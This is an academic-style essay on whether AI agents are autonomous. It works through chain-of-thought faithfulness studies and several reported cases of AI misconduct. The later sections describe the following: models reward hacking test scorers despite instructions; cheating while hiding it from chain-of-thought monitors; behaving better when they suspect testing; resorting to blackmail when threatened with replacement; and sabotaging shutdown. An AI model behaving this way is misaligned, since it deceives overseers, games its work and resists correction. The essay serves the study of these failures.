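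Wheeler suggests treating the three aspects as coordinates in an "autonomy space". N would move along the first axis if it learned its penalty from experience, and along the third if its makers let it examine and revise the penalty. An agent could score high on one axis and low on the others, so the question of whether it is autonomous would often have no simple answer.

He objects that an agent could score high on all three and still not be fully autonomous, because it must also be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. Boden hints at this ability when she mentions individual learning and reflection, but she does not explain it. Explaining what makes a plan the agent's own would require an account of the self, and perhaps of consciousness.

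Wheeler proposes starting with an easier question, whether a machine could add new values to the set that governs its behaviour. He cites Fay Niker and colleagues, who argue that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. AI researchers have used the same method for decades.

Suppose P starts 80 per cent confident that its patients care more about speed than about careful handling. It then receives two complaints about broken bottles, each three times as likely if patients care more about careful handling. The odds in favour of speed fall from 4:1 to 4:3 after the first complaint, and to 4:9 after the second. P is now only about 31 per cent confident that speed matters more, so it starts to drive gently.

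P has revised what it tries to do, which the original P could not do. But it has only changed its belief about what patients want, and it still aims to give them that. No number of complaints would count as evidence against this aim unless P had a further standard for judging it. Bayesian inference could therefore explain how an agent adjusts a life-plan, but it does not yet explain why the plan is the agent's own.

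### Dung's five dimensions

A wider profile comes from Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. His subject is agency, and he treats autonomy as one of its five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimal level, an agent aims for certain states in many situations and returns to them when something disturbs it. At a high level, it represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and picks the action with the highest expected value.
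- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous agent can start acting without anyone prompting it. A highly autonomous one also learns, and can develop behaviour and goals that its designer did not intend.
- Efficacy. An agent has none if it only gives information to a human who then acts. Its efficacy is low if it acts under human supervision or only in a virtual world, and high if it acts on the physical world without help.
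- Planning. At the minimal level, an agent has learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others. Higher scores require coherent plans over longer periods.
- Intentionality. The agent acts for reasons. Dung proposes that it is enough to have beliefs, in a sense that does not require consciousness, and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

A system must be at least somewhat goal-directed to score on any other dimension. A robot that chose all its movements at random might appear autonomous and efficacious, but Dung would not count it as an agent because it would not be pursuing any goal.

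The profile does not depend on whether an agent evolved or was built, so Hakli and Mäkelä's robot could in principle score as high as a person. Learning still matters, since Dung gives less credit for inborn abilities. He thinks the designer keeps a lot of control when much of an agent's behaviour is fixed in advance.

The table applies his definitions to the four robots and to a language-model agent like the one in *PreFlect*, doing a task on websites under a person's supervision. It scores each robot as a whole, not only its decision at the light. It assumes all four start their rounds without a prompt, find their way back when something blocks the route, and do not learn.

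| Dimension | R | P | C | N | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High | Minimal | High | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | None until someone gives it a task |
| Efficacy | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Planning | None | None | None | None | At least minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | None | None | Unclear |

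C scores above zero because only its crossings are random, and it still carries each package to the right patient. Dung requires an agent to learn at least some of what it knows about means and ends, so P and N score zero on planning because their designers built in all of it. This is odd, since P compares routes several streets ahead. A chess program that searches twenty moves ahead by hand-written rules would also score zero on planning.

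The language-model agent learned its way of working through tasks, so it does better on planning. It may also deserve a high score for goal-directedness on decisions where it compares expected results. Its score for intentionality is unclear. It can write down and revise reasons, but this counts only if it acts on those reasons.

ChatGPT's score for autonomy depends partly on how people use it. Dung rates it as having no autonomy because it does nothing until someone writes to it. If an operator left the same model running day and night to look for problems on a website, it would start tasks without a new prompt and would presumably score higher.

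For Dung, one system is more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. P therefore ranks above R. Neither P nor the language-model agent ranks above the other, because P has more autonomy and efficacy but the language-model agent is better at planning. R and C have the same profile, as do P and N, so the five dimensions don't capture C's unpredictability or N's capacity to violate a norm.

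Dung's method also has the uncomfortable consequence that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, lacks efficacy and so has diminished agency, although he stresses that she scores high on everything else. Few people would conclude that she governs herself less well than a delivery robot. A profile with a separate score for each dimension makes her capacity to govern herself easy to see, while a single total might conceal it.

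Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold for agency against accounts based only on dimensions and degrees. They argue that calling something an agent changes how we behave towards it. People who know that their cat likes pushing things off surfaces stop leaving mugs on the table. We rely on machines but do not trust them as we trust people, and if language models have only some agent-like qualities, we should keep fail-safes in place.

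This shows that people sometimes need to make a yes-or-no decision, but it doesn't show that one threshold suits every decision. A company deciding whether to leave an agent alone with its accounts should look at the agent's efficacy and at how it forms new goals. Someone deciding whether to reason with the agent would care more about its intentionality. Both need a threshold, but they could sensibly set it on different dimensions.

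### Dropping the word or confining it

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) blame a metaphor for fears such as that of autonomous weapons choosing their own wars. AI researchers call several kinds of computation autonomous, while the public takes the word to mean something close to human freedom and concludes that the machines have interests of their own.

Johnson and Verdicchio define autonomy in a way that programmers can apply. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without intervention, but that is not enough to make it autonomous, because its author fixed every step when writing it. They compare it with a program that buys shares in the best company available, based on data that arrive as it runs. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose and another picks the first in alphabetical order. Both versions determine what to do while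 running, based on their surroundings, but the second is more autonomous because it does so without a human.

They also think people exaggerate how unpredictable machines are. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can't foresee its exact path but knows it will not climb the walls. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned a lot from its users, but not how to use internet banking.

They similarly reject a scenario in which a chess robot kills the person who tries to unplug it, because somebody would have had to give the robot the necessary sensors, mechanical parts and instructions. They call the habit of leaving such people out "sociotechnical blindness" and recommend using "AI system" to mean the machine together with the people and institutions that make it work.

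The argument from missing parts is weaker for today's language-model agents than it was for Tay. An agent with a web browser can already reach a bank's website, and nobody needs to write an instruction for each thing it might do there. But people still chose to give it the browser, so Johnson and Verdicchio are right that an account of what the agent does should include those people.

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon doubts that even the engineers' sense of "autonomous" fits the way people develop machines. He draws on Richard Alterman's distinction between the stage when developers prepare a system and the stage when it runs. When a running system hits an error, the developers take it back, repair it and release it again. Its intelligence therefore results from joint work, and Tollon finds no clear line between its autonomous and non-autonomous states.

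But operational autonomy concerns only what happens during a task. A robot that spent March in a workshop may still cross the city without help in April, just as a surgeon who goes back for training every spring still operates without a supervisor afterwards.

Tollon's objection to the moral sense is more convincing. Johnson reserves this sense for humans because she thinks they choose freely in a way that machines do not. Tollon replies that this takes a controversial side in the free will debate, by assuming that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism. Anyone who adopted Johnson's definition would have to settle that debate before deciding whether a drone was autonomous.

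Tollon mentions less loaded definitions of autonomy, such as acting in accordance with one's aims, governing oneself, or being free from coercion and manipulation. Many philosophers already use the word in roughly these ways, so his objection applies more to Johnson's definition than to the word itself. He also expects that machines will one day set their own goals and update their own programs, and accepts that they would then be autonomous in the engineers' sense.

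Merel Noorman treats autonomy as a concept that people use to describe and organise the world, and whose limits depend on context. For example, an engineer may call a drone autonomous to distinguish it from one that a pilot steers, while a lawyer trying to find out who ordered a strike may not find the word useful. In Noorman's view, better technology alone will not make machines equal to people, because treating them as equals would be a choice about values. Tollon reports that Noorman and Johnson would accept engineers' use of the word as long as the engineers made clear which sense they meant.

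A graded notion of autonomy can still be useful, and Johnson and Verdicchio's own definition is graded, since it ranks one share-buying program above another. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two delivery robots, one that staff must rescue on 20 of every 100 trips and one they must rescue on 2. The hospital needs these figures to decide how many people to keep on call, and can use them without believing that either robot governs itself. The figures also make clear which sense of autonomy is meant, as Johnson and Noorman ask, whereas calling both robots "autonomous" would not tell staff how they differ.

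## Whether a language model's written reasoning produces its actions

Suppose robot R's makers fitted it with a printer. At every red light R prints a note, "Waiting takes 90 seconds and the footbridge takes 120, so I will wait", and then stops. The note describes a comparison, but R's fixed rule would make it stop whatever the note contained. R still does not deliberate, and the note is not evidence that it governs itself.

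A language model's chain of thought could be like R's note. Deliberation can mark autonomy only if it helps cause the action, and the text a model writes before acting may not do so. The network might determine the answer while processing the question and then produce a justification for it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that writing the reasoning before the answer does not show that the reasoning caused the answer.

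Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. The deliberation view requires only that the model's choice depend on its written comparison of the options, and it can do so even if the text leaves out other influences.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In another experiment, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue.

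In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning.

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of science questions. The model probably did not need to work anything out to answer the science questions. It scored 96 per cent on the easiest set with or without a chain of thought, whereas reasoning raised its algebra score from 28 to 43 per cent.

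Reasoning could also affect answers without improving them. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, it affected the model's answers more than on any other set except algebra, yet the score rose only from 42 to 43 per cent. On a text-completion test, the score fell from 71 to 66 per cent. These results are consistent with the deliberation view, since people can also deliberate badly.

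On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. On addition problems, models relied less on their written working when they were larger or the sums were easier. These results are awkward for the view that reliance on written reasoning marks autonomy, because on that view a model would become less autonomous as it became more capable. The larger model may no longer need the intermediate steps, like the experienced driver who slows down on ice without comparing alternatives.

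These models date from 2023, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. Difficulty still seems to matter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a similar test, in which errors are injected and their effect on what the model writes next is measured. It concludes that the difficulty of the task shapes the causal role of the reasoning. The position of a step matters too. For *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers corrupted steps at different points in solutions to bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems, and identified a "reasoning horizon", the point at which a step most influences the answer. A long chain of thought may therefore continue for several paragraphs that have no effect on the answer after the comparison that decides it.

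Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model as much text to process but no content. Its accuracy did not improve on any set. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same. The benefit therefore came from what the reasoning expressed, not from extra computing. This agrees with the earlier argument that fitting robot P with a slower chip would not make it more autonomous.

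A changed answer shows that the text had an effect, but the model may not have compared options. Multiplying two percentages, for instance, involves no options to compare. To test for deliberation, an experimenter would have to edit the expected result of an option, as in the earlier example of the two trains.

### Planting a hint

The other main test changes the question instead of the reasoning. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A far more often than to the options the hint doesn't name, the hint must have influenced many of its answers. The experimenter then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

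In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues compared language models' answers to similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. Such experiments challenge a simple picture, described in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer.

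Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their hints included the professor's opinion, invented data about the question that listed its answer, and computer code that appeared to grade the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that such models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

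Later studies separate the working that a reasoning model writes first from the answer it then shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The model acknowledged the hint only in its working in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and in both in the remaining 32 per cent or so.

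The written reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in nearly nine cases out of ten, compared with less than 20 per cent. The two figures come from different models and hints, and admissions are hard to count. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 per cent of its written reasoning and 0.0 per cent of its answers, but warns that these rates come from keyword searches and are only indicative. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a language model to look for admissions. The model found only 31 per cent of the real admissions, and only 36 per cent of the passages it flagged were real admissions.

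*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that a model may omit a hint because its report is incomplete, not because the reasoning is a sham. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. This figure rose sharply with more samples when the hint was the professor's opinion, but hardly rose when the hint was hidden in data about the question. Incomplete reporting therefore explains some kinds of omission better than others.

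An unmentioned hint can affect a model's choice in two ways, and the difference matters for the deliberation view. Suppose a website prints one of two trains in bold, and a model that books tickets picks that train without mentioning the bold type. The bold type may have settled the choice before the model wrote anything, in which case its reasoning is like R's note. Or it may have made the model overestimate how punctual the train is, and the written comparison then settled the choice. In that case the model did deliberate, but from a biased estimate. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* favours the second kind of explanation, at least for many cases, and suggests that training has taught models to write down the intermediate results they need, but not to list everything that influenced those results.

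An experimenter can't distinguish these cases with the hint test alone, but can do so by editing the model's written reasoning. If the experimenter corrected the estimate of punctuality and the model switched trains, the comparison had some effect on its choice.

Korsgaard's version of the view is harder to satisfy, because a model cannot step back from an influence that it never represents. A model comes closer if it notes in its written reasoning that a professor favours A and then considers whether the professor is likely to be right. Noting the professor's view is not enough, because the model might follow it without assessing it.

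The test may also be becoming less useful. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. When a model doesn't use a hint, the test can't show whether its written reasoning accurately reports what influenced its answer.

### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

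METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, suspected that Anthropic's hints were too easy. A model can read "the answer is (A)" in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR repeated Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got the same results within error, and then made the hints harder.

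They replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models consistently failed and could not answer by guessing. They also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a software change, which gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. A model had to count the line's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

METR estimated how likely each model was to work out each clue without writing anything. It classified the clue as requiring a chain of thought if that probability was 1 per cent or less. Across 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors.

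METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's. METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained every major step, even if the model claimed to have seen the calculation in a dream. When METR required the chain of thought to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues. METR also used a prompt it called rather unnatural to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time.

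The looser standard is the relevant one for the deliberation view, which concerns whether the text carries the steps that produce the answer. The result is good evidence that models use their written reasoning to reach an answer when a task is too hard for a single pass. This fits the 2023 results on algebra problems, where reasoning changed the answer and raised the score.

The evidence that a model's written reasoning produces its actions is weaker for easy decisions. A model can probably see in a single pass that a train arriving at seven is better than one arriving at nine, so writing out the comparison may have no effect on its choice. Planning a journey with four changes, a fixed budget and a station that closes at ten is more likely to require written steps. The text may matter least for the most everyday decisions, so whether a model's reasoning counts as deliberation has to be tested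 on each kind of decision.

### Whether more reasoning gives better results

Developers train models to produce longer reasoning because it helps with many problems. But Gema, Hägele and colleagues constructed tasks on which it made answers worse (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In one task, where the correct answer was always 2, a question mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were.

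In some runs, the researchers set a budget for the length of the model's reasoning. In others, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They also asked models how they felt about being switched off, using multiple-choice questions from an earlier set of safety tests.

| Task | Model | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% correct | 85–90% correct |
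| Counting, with five irrelevant statements and length left to the model | DeepSeek R1 | 70% correct | 30% correct |
| Counting, with irrelevant computer code | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% correct | About 80% correct |
| Accepting being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% of answers | 47% of answers |
| Accepting being switched off | OpenAI's o3 | 72% of answers | 76% of answers |

DeepSeek R1's decline is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. A model that sets its own reasoning length may write more when it is already failing at the problem, so the extra length could be a result of the error. Claude Opus 4's performance also declined when the researchers set the reasoning budget, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

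The model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. It mentions the irrelevant details, then the simple answer, and then returns to the details. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it a few worked examples largely corrected this.

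Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, however, and o3 did better with more reasoning when the distraction was computer code and the researchers set its reasoning budget. In other experiments, the benefit levelled off. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning raised the accuracy of one model that interprets sound to 76.5 per cent. A version whose training penalised overthinking reached 77.1 per cent with only about 35 to 40 tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) likewise reports diminishing returns on questions that mainly require knowledge, and cites research in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer.

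These results undermine the idea that the length of a model's reasoning measures the quality of its deliberation. On the counting task, the longer text contained more discussion of details that were irrelevant to the answer. Overthinking a question about fruit does not make a model less self-governing, though, because autonomy is different from accuracy.

The questions about being switched off bear more directly on self-government, because they concern what the model wants. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference. With a large reasoning budget, it more often described a reluctance to stop operating, though it also questioned whether the reluctance was real or simulated. The amount of reasoning evidently influenced its answer, but that does not show which answer was its own. Korsgaard would give more authority to the answer that survived reflection, if the model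 could reflect in her sense. But Huckleberry Finn's unreflective response to Jim seems to have been more his own than the conclusion he reasoned his way to, which is a reason for caution.

Perhaps neither answer expresses a preference. A model that has learned from human writing may produce more emotional language simply because long passages of self-examination usually contain it. Gema and colleagues found a consistent decline of this kind only in Claude Sonnet 4, and most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

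### Training a model to reason about its rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method aims to improve a model's conduct by teaching it to think about what it ought to do. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a model that already reasons well receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and a response. Developers then train a model to produce the same reasoning and response from the request alone, so that it learns to identify the rules and reason about them for itself.

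In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a test of whether this method reduces covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. The rate for o4-mini, a smaller model, fell by a similar factor. Some serious failures remained, though they were rare.

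The training also raised the proportion of runs in which o3 wrote that someone might be testing it, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. OpenAI and Apollo found evidence that models act covertly less often when they believe they are being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater respect for the rules.

It is unclear how much of the fall in covert action came from the model recognising that it was being tested. If both rates come from the same runs, the 2.2-percentage-point rise in stated awareness could directly account for at most 2.2 of the 12.6 points by which covert action fell. But a model might recognise a test without writing this down, and its written reasoning would not reveal those cases. Baum and colleagues conclude that the two effects cannot be cleanly separated.

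Even without this confound, the result would not show that reasoning about rules improved the model's conduct. OpenAI and Apollo compared a model before and after training that changed both what it wrote and what it did. The training might have made the model less inclined to act covertly and separately taught it to cite rules. An experimenter could test this by taking runs in which the trained model cites a rule and then complies, deleting or reversing the passage about the rule, and letting the model continue. If covert actions returned, the reasoning was helping to prevent them.

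Baum and colleagues object more generally that, wherever violations of a rule are noticed, a model that accepts the rule earns the same reward as one that follows it only where a violation would be noticed. Written reasoning does not settle which one the developer has trained, because training shapes that text too. They cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its chain of thought. Under strong pressure from this reward, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. The remaining text was closer to R's note than to a record of how the model chose.

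That objection is about whether a model respects its rules, which deliberation does not require. A model would be deliberating if it wrote out the chance of being caught, compared it with the gain from cheating and then cheated. The deliberation view has a problem, though, because a developer who penalised such text might remove the comparison from the written reasoning but not from the network.

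### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but better at respecting safety restrictions. The evidence comes from tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and tries to infer what Astra did and why.

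Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning than its predecessor, sometimes almost none, and often leaving out information the monitor needed. When it wrote more, the difference between the two models mostly disappeared. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra seems to have less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words.

In a few tests the difference persisted even when the reasoning was long. One test used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them on independent grounds. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. The open-weight models showed the reverse pattern, mentioning hints in their reasoning but leaving them out of their answers.

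Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI instructed models to change their chains of thought, for example by avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window in its reasoning, then gave the correct answer.

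The text about the desk did not produce that answer. Astra presumably recalled a fact it had learned in training, which requires no written steps. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required that reasoning. In a physics problem where Astra had to alternate capital and small letters, the text still contained the calculation. A year earlier, METR found the same division between tasks a model can do in a single pass and tasks for which it has to write out its reasoning.

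However, the boundary between these two kinds of task may be moving. If Astra can do in one pass what earlier models had to write out, it may compare as many options as they did while writing less. The comparison would then happen inside the network, where editing the written reasoning would not reveal it.

### People who misreport their reasons

People also give mistaken accounts of why they acted, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. A model behaves very similarly when it follows a planted hint and gives another reason for its answer.

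In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most participants did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

Few philosophers conclude from such experiments that people never deliberate, and it would be inconsistent to conclude this about language models merely because their written reasoning omits hints. The shoppers explained their choices after making them, so their explanations could not have caused those choices. A model, however, writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the text may affect the answer even when it explains the answer poorly.

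Researchers can also intervene in a model's reasoning in ways they can't with a person's. Lanham and colleagues stopped their model partway through its reasoning, replaced one step and let it continue, which Nisbett and Wilson could not have done with a shopper's thoughts.

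## How to tell a chosen violation from a malfunction

A toaster with worn insulation may shock its owner, but it violates no norm, because nothing in it represents a rule against shocking people. Similarly, if robot P's brakes failed at the red light, it would roll across the road, and a bystander would see much the same thing as when N crosses with urgent medicine. If autonomy requires the capacity to violate norms, only N's crossing is evidence of autonomy, so we need a way to tell the two apart.

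Since 2025, several groups have reported that language-model agents broke rules, and people disagree about whether the agents chose to. Four questions help with such cases, because each can rule out a different innocent explanation:

- Did the agent represent the norm as applying to what it was doing? If not, it acted in ignorance.
- Was compliance open to it? If not, it could not have obeyed.
- Does the violation vary with the stakes or the penalty? If not, it may be a reflex.
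- Does the violation persist when someone makes the instruction clear? If not, the agent may have misunderstood what people wanted.

P has no traffic rule in its program, cannot stop once its brakes have failed, and would roll just as far on a routine delivery. When its delivery is urgent, N passes all four tests. It represents the rule, it could wait, and it does wait when the delivery is routine. Repeating the rule to N would not change its behavior, because N already counts breaking the rule as 10 penalty points.

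An experimenter who varies the stakes should change only the label on the package and keep the weight the same. If urgent packages were heavier, P's worn brakes might fail more often with urgent medicine on board, and its crossings would seem to depend on the urgency.

A violation that continues after the instructions are made clearer is weak evidence of choice by itself, because a robot with a jammed motor would also keep failing to follow them. To count as chosen, the violation should also vary with the stakes.

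### Models that cheat on their tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got high scores by exploiting the way METR scored a task instead of doing the task. In one example, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation and compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote found the answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it.

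An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one large set of software tasks. On a second set, it cheated in about 30 per cent of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the second set, which made cheating easier and may have led it to consider cheating. The tasks may also have been harder.

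There is good evidence that o3 could recognise the norm. After o3 produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. These answers show that o3 could tell the plan was wrong when asked afterwards, but not that it represented this while planning. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what users wanted, so those cases look more like ignorance.

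METR left one task out of its examples because it could not tell why models had broken the rules. The instructions allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones, which could earn a very high score. They may have learned to break the restriction to get a higher score, or they may have forgotten it.

The model o3 could have complied by submitting an honest program that ran more slowly. People who tried METR's tasks also had a reason to cheat, because METR paid them more for better scores. But METR knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did.

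To find out whether o3 had misunderstood, METR added different instructions to one task and ran it 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and most runs still included a plan to cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a similar result from adapted versions of this and other experiments. Of the five models it compares, o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to.

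Another added instruction presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, but o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. This is weak evidence that o3 was indifferent to the stakes. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, so a moderate fall would have been easy to miss. METR adds that o3 may have recognised the story as contrived.

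Cheating that hardly responds to instructions or stakes looks more like a habit than a decision. METR's explanation supports this reading. o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so METR infers that it learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned rewards. But a habit is different from a fault like worn insulation. A cashier who got used to pocketing small change in her last job may do it in her new one without thinking, and still know that it is theft. She could stop if she thought about it, though, whereas o3 kept cheating despite METR's reminders.

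### Agents with obstacles in their way

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which models worked as agents in simulated companies and faced obstacles to their goals, such as a plan to replace them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, to acts that could have led to someone's death.

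Anthropic wrote that these acts emerged "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". If so, they were chosen violations. But this conclusion relies heavily on what the models wrote before acting, which does not always show what caused the action.

The design supports part of the claim. A model could always have complied by doing nothing. The models acted harmfully when an obstacle blocked a goal, which suggests that their actions depended on what was at stake. Anthropic also told the models explicitly not to do such things, which reduced the harm but did not end it. Unclear limits therefore seem to explain only some of the behaviour.

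Anthropic's researchers built these situations to see what would happen, and said at the time that they knew of no such case in real use. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that an invented situation can contain conflicting directives or nudges that its designers overlook. A model's response to them can then look like a motive of its own. This warning applies most strongly to the experiments on shutting models down.

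### The dispute over shutdown instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Some models, o3 most often, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

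Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offers a simpler explanation. The user had asked for both a finished set of answers and a shutdown, which could not both happen, and had not made clear which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions step by step. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown message. They ran each version 1,000 times.

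| What the model was facing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown message with no earlier warning | 7% |
| An earlier instruction to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

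The 7 per cent in the top row overstates the resistance. This strict count treats a model as failing if it looked at a file before complying or tried to save its work. Some models issued no command because they treated stopping as the way to accept a shutdown. The researchers therefore also told the model to keep asking for problems.

The model's written reasoning fits their explanation. Whenever it did not follow an earlier instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle.

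On these results, Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the test of clear instructions. But a critic argued that the clearer instructions had changed how the model weighed its reasons, rather than removed a confusion. A model can work out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, the critic said, and then give this less weight than an explicit order. Strengthening the order would change the model's decision, much as raising N's penalty from 10 to 1,000 would stop it crossing. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and reasoning about this one task were enough to explain everything they had seen. The results did not rule out a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, but gave no reason to believe in one.

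These readings are hard to choose between because the new instruction both removed a doubt about what the user wanted and put more weight on one side. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes changing the prompt or environment as by far the most effective way to check a supposed motive, but says the main difficulty is that an experimenter may not know what an edit really changed.

The bottom row of the table gives the critic some support. Even before the instructions were clarified, the model complied every time when shutdown no longer prevented it from finishing the task. This is what we would expect if its resistance was a choice. But a confused model would also comply, since the two instructions no longer conflicted. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the wording the same and varying how much of the task was unfinished. If the model resisted more with ten problems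 left than with one, the better explanation would be that it was weighing the unfinished work against the instruction to shut down.

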